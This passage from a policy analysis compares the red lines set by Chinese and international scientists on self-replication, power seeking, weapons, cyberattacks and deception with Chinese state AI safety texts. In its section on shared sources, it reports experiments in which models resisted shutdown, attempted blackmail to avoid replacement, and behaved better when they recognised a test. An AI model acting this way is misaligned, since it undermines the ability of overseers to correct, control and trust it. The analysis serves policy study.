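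The Fudan team and the Shanghai laboratory therefore reached opposite conclusions about the same red line, though they may still agree about what the models can do. Copying files on an unguarded computer crosses the line as the Beijing signatories worded it, but apparently falls short of the laboratory's thresholds. Unless a government chose between these tests before adopting the Beijing wording, companies would make that choice themselves.

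### Concordia AI's monitoring results

Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise, has tracked such risks across companies since late 2025. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, and its staff helped write the Shanghai framework, so the organisation measures models partly against ideas it helped develop.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives early results for four kinds of risk. Over one year, the highest risk score reached by any model rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemical risks. This record cannot fall, so it shows how dangerous the worst model is but not whether most models are getting worse. GPT and Claude models had consistently low scores. The cyber offence scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell.

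In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". It had launched a second version of the monitoring platform on 19 July, so the August figures may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones. Concordia did not call the threshold a red line in the announcement's headline.

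Concordia AI's partnership with Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) is more interesting than another set of scores because Z.AI, as a developer, can hold back a model, whereas Concordia can only warn about one. Z.AI grew out of research at Tsinghua, its founder signed the Beijing statement, and the company backed the Global Call. In November 2026, the two organisations published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Any decision to hold back an open-weight model has to come before release.

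## How far state texts match the scientists' red lines

No Chinese state text prohibits crossing any of the five red lines that IDAIS scientists drew up in Beijing in March 2024. TC260 has warned about all five. Leaders and diplomats mostly address them through a general call for human control. China's firmest bans are in its binding rules, which deal mainly with other subjects.

### The five red lines in four kinds of text

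The table gives each red line one of four marks for each kind of state text. "Prohibited" would mean a text forbids someone to build, release or use an AI system that crosses the line. "Named" means officials describe the danger specifically as a risk. "General" means they only call for human control, controllable AI or the prevention of misuse and harm. "Absent" means even such general wording does not cover the danger.

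| IDAIS red line | Diplomatic documents | Technical guidance | Leaders, ministers and positions put to other governments | Domestic law and standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | General | Named: self-copying from 2024, self-improvement in 2026 | General | Absent |
| Power seeking | General | Named: seeking power and outside resources | General | Absent |
| Assisting weapon development | General | Named, with advice on training data | Named, for chemicals only | General |
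| Cyberattacks | Named in 2026, as a threat to infrastructure | Named, including attacks that an agent starts by itself | Named in 2026, by the state security minister | General |
| Deceiving designers or regulators | General | Named in 2026 | General | Absent |

These marks are generous to the state. For example, a sentence about human control counts as covering deception, even though its drafters may never have thought of a model that cheats on its safety tests. In the last column, weapons and cyberattacks get a "general" because a recipe for nerve gas or working attack code could fall under the rules on content that harms health or national security. Those rules apply to what a public service produces and don't restrict a model's abilities.

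The table leaves out ordinary criminal law. Chinese prosecutors can charge someone for breaking into a cloud server whether or not they used AI, but laws against hacking don't specify which models developers must withhold.

Outside the technical guidance, officials name only weapons and cyberattacks, the two dangers that involve people using AI to hurt others. Leaders and diplomats don't name the risks that an AI system might copy itself, gather power or deceive its makers, and refer instead to "human control".

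### The closest match and the widest gap

The state texts match the scientists' red lines most closely on cyberattacks. Framework 3.0 covers both conditions of the scientists' red line, autonomy and serious harm. TC260 says that an agent that starts an attack by itself could, in serious cases, cause a large-scale cybersecurity incident with no warning (大范围无预警的网络安全事件).

Other officials describe a different danger. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is worried about foreigners who attack China with AI. In September 2026, he warned that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The Straits Times reports that he singled out two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. The match on autonomous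 attacks therefore depends on one non-binding document. The Cybersecurity Law's new AI article doesn't directly address the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, as *AI Safety in China #23* points out.

Weapons are the second-closest match. TC260's description is further from the scientists' wording, but its advice to keep sensitive weapons data out of training comes closer than anything else in these texts to an instruction a developer could follow.

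The widest gap is over self-improvement. The scientists would forbid it without human approval and assistance, while TC260 only asks people to watch it.

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou lets a model choose its own training data, rewrite its training code and test its successor, after a manager has approved the run. The laboratory has crossed the Beijing red line, which requires human assistance as well as approval. Under Framework 3.0, the laboratory should be watchful, and the Interim Measures, the main rules for chatbots, don't apply if it keeps the model for internal use. The table shows the same gap for power seeking, but that gap matters less in practice because the scientists' word "unduly" is too vague to show what a government would have to adopt.

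### Limits that only the state asserts

The Chinese state also draws lines that are not on the scientists' list. In the Initiative, China opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and it opposes cutting their AI supply chains. The Interim Measures ban content that incites subversion or harms the national image.

TC260 included the supply-chain complaint, which concerns American trade policy, in its technical guidance. Framework 3.0 classes it among AI's "inherent" safety risks, alongside backdoors and faulty components. TC260 writes that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut the global AI supply chain "maliciously" (恶意), the same word used in the Chinese text of the Initiative.

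Chen's article shows how a security official ranks these concerns. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) reports that Chen listed six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. According to China Daily, he said hostile forces were using generative AI to spread political rumours, and called this a direct threat to "political, institutional and ideological security". He also opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers". China Daily's account does not include an AI system escaping human control among the dangers, although the day after his article appeared, TC260 released Framework 3.0, which has a section on preventing loss of control.

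The scientists probably left such limits out because their statements were about catastrophe and needed foreign signatures. Many of their Western colleagues would not have signed a statement with a clause on subversive content or chip exports. The omission doesn't show that the Chinese signatories disagree with the state on either issue.

The two sets of concerns overlap on one issue, loss of control over AI. Sheehan and Singer describe the Party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A government that cares mainly about its own authority still has a strong reason to stop a model from copying itself across the country's servers. It could adopt several of the scientists' red lines without sharing their reasons.

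### Did the scientists shape the official texts?

The overlap between the scientists' list and TC260's warnings has several possible explanations. If the scientists shaped the official texts, they should be among the drafters, their wording should predate the official wording, and the official texts should repeat their unusual phrasing.

The best example of experts' language carrying over into a state text is still the 2021 call by Xue Lan's committee for permanent human control, which reappeared in the Initiative two years later. Framework 1.0 came six months after the Beijing statement, so the timing is consistent with the scientists' red lines having influenced it, but the wording is a poor match. Its sentence on loss of control mentions self-copying and the pursuit of power, but also self-awareness, which is not on the scientists' list. It omits deception, on which the scientists' other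 four red lines depend, and their condition about human approval and assistance. A drafter working from the Beijing list would probably have produced something closer.

The evidence that signatories helped draft state texts is suggestive at most. Sheehan and Singer found leading laboratories and universities in the acknowledgments of Framework 2.0, so some signatories' employers may have contributed, but Sheehan and Singer do not trace any passage to a signatory. The expert with the clearest record of official drafting is Xu Ye, who is not a signatory. Xu, of a think tank under the science ministry, helped draft several Five-Year Plans and China's 2017 AI plan. In March 2025 Xu and colleagues warned that AI could help people design bioweapons, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. They recommended listing dual-use technologies and registering the institutions that work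 on them.

Singer and colleagues write that academics often carry policy ideas to China's leaders. In June 2025, they took a recent speech by Xi as a sign that the experts behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership. They probably meant his remarks to the Politburo that April on monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. AI Safety in China described those remarks as unusually specific and noted that the government had never before spoken of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI.

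But Xi's speechwriters could have found the phrase without help from CnAISDA. Warning and emergency response are standard terms in Chinese disaster planning, and the national emergency plan had included AI since February. Zheng Nanning, who lectured at the session, was a computer-vision specialist and former delegate to three Party congresses. He was not an IDAIS signatory and had rarely discussed large models in public.

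Some of the shared wording clearly came from officials. TC260 took the "safety bottom line" in principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0 from official wording that was then two months old. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, the expert report that Zeng Yi co-led, bases its proposals on the vision of "a community with a shared future for humankind", one of Xi's best-known diplomatic phrases. It also chooses the United Nations as the venue, as China prefers. Using such language makes sense for experts who want officials to read their work, and the CAC had good reason to welcome it.

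### Shared sources

Another explanation is that the scientists and the officials read the same research. If so, both should cite the same experiments but select and phrase the results in their own ways.

*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a January report by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, offers good evidence for this. Its passage on models that resist control relies almost entirely on foreign sources. One is an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests. Another is a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing replacement, tried to blackmail the people responsible in up to 84% of runs. The passage also covers models that behave better when they recognise a test.

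Palisade's experiment is also a likely source for the shutdown case that TC260 included in Framework 3.0 eight months later, drawing on unnamed industry reports. The signatories of the July 2025 IDAIS statement had access to the same findings.

The pattern extends to scholars outside IDAIS. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying of Tongji University divided AI's national security risks into technical defects, misuse and society's failure to respond. AI Safety in China likens his categories to those in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries led by Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the IDAIS statements. TC260 had already made a similar division in 2024, into inherent, application and derivative risks.

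Shared sources explain the technical warnings better than direct influence does. They also explain why TC260 has no prohibitions, since an experiment can show that a model resists shutdown but not what a government should forbid. They explain CnAISDA's call for consensus on "risks and red lines" less well, because it follows the IDAIS statements too closely to be a coincidence.

### Room for positions the state has not adopted

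The state may also be letting scientists explore ideas that it is not ready to endorse. If so, we would expect officials to know about the red lines, let well-placed people promote them, and neither adopt nor reject them.

CAICT's January report shows that at least one state institution knew about the red lines and regarded them as unofficial. It says that Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others called in Shanghai for behavioural red lines for AI (行为红线). This appears under a heading about "track-two dialogues" (二轨对话) held by industry and academia. In diplomacy, the term means talks among people who do not represent their governments.

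CAICT uses the words differently in its own advice. Under "red lines and bottom lines" (红线底线), it tells companies to set safety goals for their products, citing as an example Alibaba's compliance rules on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. For frontier risks, it tells companies to write "risk criteria" (风险准则) for how much risk they will accept, and cites OpenAI's policy as a model. CAICT therefore applies "red line" to legal compliance and lets each company decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. Elsewhere in the report, it says a New York State law draws "safety red lines" (安全红线) for the most advanced models.

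Experts with official ties have taken positions well beyond government policy without apparent penalty. According to MIRI, Zeng signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and he now helps lead CnAISDA. By contrast, Beijing rejected American calls to slow AI development in September 2026, according to Rao.

In an essay that Concordia AI summarises, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues that the State Council should be able to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. He wants strict conditions on this power and would introduce it only after China has a comprehensive AI law. Zhou admits that Chinese legal scholars do not agree that such a law is necessary. His proposal would do more than any current state text to close the gap over self-improvement, because the government could act before a company released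 anything.

This evidence fits indifference almost as well as deliberate exploration. Officials might ignore the scientists' red lines because they want to see how other governments react, or because they have more pressing things to do. An internal instruction to a scientist, or an official request for a study of a particular red line, would distinguish these explanations. The closest evidence of this kind is Framework 3.0's call for research into "consensus norms" on catastrophic risk, which slightly favours exploration.

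### Reassurance abroad and the silence on the Global Call

The least flattering explanation is that Beijing uses the scientists to reassure foreigners. Signs of this would be texts written mainly for foreign readers, more safety language in the English versions than in the Chinese, and little follow-up within China.

CnAISDA, which launched in Paris and has an English name that puts safety first, shows all three signs. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". They found little evidence that CnAISDA would take on domestic work such as testing models. They also think the experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, so the state may be using them for its own purposes.

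This explanation doesn't fit the technical guidance, because its main audience is domestic. It doesn't fit Lu's essay either, because he published it in a magazine run by the People's Daily, where few foreigners would see it.

With less than a month left before the organisers' deadline, no Chinese ministry, regulator or senior leader appears to have endorsed or replied to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, though Beijing could have pleased many foreign scientists by welcoming it. MIRI's memo on promising signals from China, updated on 13 October 2026, contains no endorsement, though MIRI would have had every reason to include one.

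The closest thing to an official answer is the support of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues describe the academy as a government-backed research centre, but it cannot make commitments for the ministries. Li Qiang's place on the organisers' list of leaders and CGTN's news report are not official answers either.

Beijing's silence on the Global Call is some evidence that reassurance is not its main purpose, but it is not decisive. The Global Call asks governments for an agreement with enforcement by a fixed date, so endorsing it would have been a bigger commitment than sending a professor to Paris. A government that wanted to look responsible without taking on obligations would behave much as China has.

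On present evidence, shared sources best explain the warnings in the technical guidance, and a wish to reassure best explains how the state presents CnAISDA. Direct influence is clearest in the principle of human control and in CnAISDA's own texts. Deliberate exploration could plausibly explain the red lines themselves, but official silence is weak evidence for it.

### Where the analysts disagree

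MIRI takes the most hopeful view, and its memo is useful because it gives exact quotations. Eight of its thirteen entries come from leaders, diplomats, TC260 or documents that China signed or issued. The other five quote CnAISDA or scholars such as Zeng. The thirteen entries support MIRI's claim that China is willing to discuss the problem, but the only specific limit they contain is the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. MIRI selected the statements to show a desire to coordinate, so it leaves out contrary evidence, such as Beijing's rejection of a slowdown a month before the update.

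Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media articles and Party documents, are more cautious. They find it credible that CnAISDA has government support, but consider its exact relationship with the government unclear. They proposed judging its domestic influence by how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety at the July 2025 Shanghai conference and whether concrete commitments followed. The premier attended, but the commitments that followed were voluntary, which suggests by this test that the experts had gained attention but had little effect on policy.

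Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argued in September 2025 that many academic debates on AI governance "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". In its view, the CAC had become cautious after the 2023 rules on generative AI and preferred to work through TC260's annual Frameworks. The CAC has since issued binding rules on AI companions, so it is not always this cautious. But those rules protect children and other users, and no item on the scientists' list has become law, which supports the newsletter's view that academic debates have limited influence.

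Geopolitechs was less accurate in predicting that the new World AI Cooperation Organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin describes the organization as an infrastructure and training initiative for developing countries. Paul Triolo found CnAISDA and its members still active in the safety workshops at the July 2026 conference.

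CAICT, which is part of the state system, gives medium-to-low priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). This seems to settle the question against the optimists. According to Concordia AI, CAICT's 58-page report of 24 November 2025 scores each risk on the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Severe, likely risks that already appear in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are common but not very harmful. Loss of control ranks lower because it is severe but unlikely soon, though CAICT recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

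The ranking reflects timing, and CAICT's method would give the danger a higher priority if it came closer. CAICT also gave much more attention to cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated two as high risk and nine as medium. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had stressed them in public.

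Two months later, CAICT's January report described the shutdown and blackmail experiments. Most of that research was already public when CAICT made its ranking, so it evidently did not regard such behaviour in a laboratory as proof that loss of control was near. In February 2026 CAICT released a new version of its safety benchmark, which according to AI Safety in China "significantly increases attention to frontier safety". The ranking shows what one influential institution thought in late 2025, and CAICT may have changed its view since then.

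Graylin and Triolo disagree more directly, although they attended the same conference and published in the same collection. Graylin reports that regulators still focus on information security and political content, and that laboratories treat safety as a compliance matter. His contacts close to the regulators defined "safety" as security and information control. He expects proposals about loss of control to fail and thinks cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical threats from criminals and terrorists is more likely to succeed. Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and believes the meaning of *anquan* (安全, "safety" or "security") is beginning to widen. He quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me".

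The comparison with the scientists' list supports Graylin on priorities, since weapons and cyberattacks are the only dangers that officials outside TC260 have named. Triolo has the better case on direction. He also found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which may be China's most capable evaluator of frontier models, has legal power to demand access to a company's model before release. Even if the government adopted a red line, it would still have to decide who could inspect a model at Alibaba or DeepSeek.

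### Whether the 2026 texts change the balance

In his July keynote, Xi raised the scientists' concerns at a higher political level than before, and Framework 3.0 treats them as nearer-term risks than earlier texts did. Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

The most practical change came in May, when the CAC and two other departments issued policy opinions on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to discover, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The opinions also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. A developer whose agent started copying itself to rented servers would be expected to notice and stop it.

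If the table's last column included these opinions, its three "absent" marks would change to "general" rather than "prohibited", because the opinions tell developers to be able to intervene but do not specify any agents they may not build.

China Daily reports that Chen wants faster progress on laws that cover AI research and development as well as its use. A law on development could cover the Hangzhou laboratory, which the Interim Measures do not, although Chen's stated reasons suggest that he would use it first against political and foreign threats.

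A technical standard may come sooner than a law. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, and AI Safety in China identifies the next thing to watch as an updated plan for safety standards from this group. If the plan included a self-replication test that models had to pass before release, one of the five red lines would for the first time have an official counterpart that a company could fail to meet.
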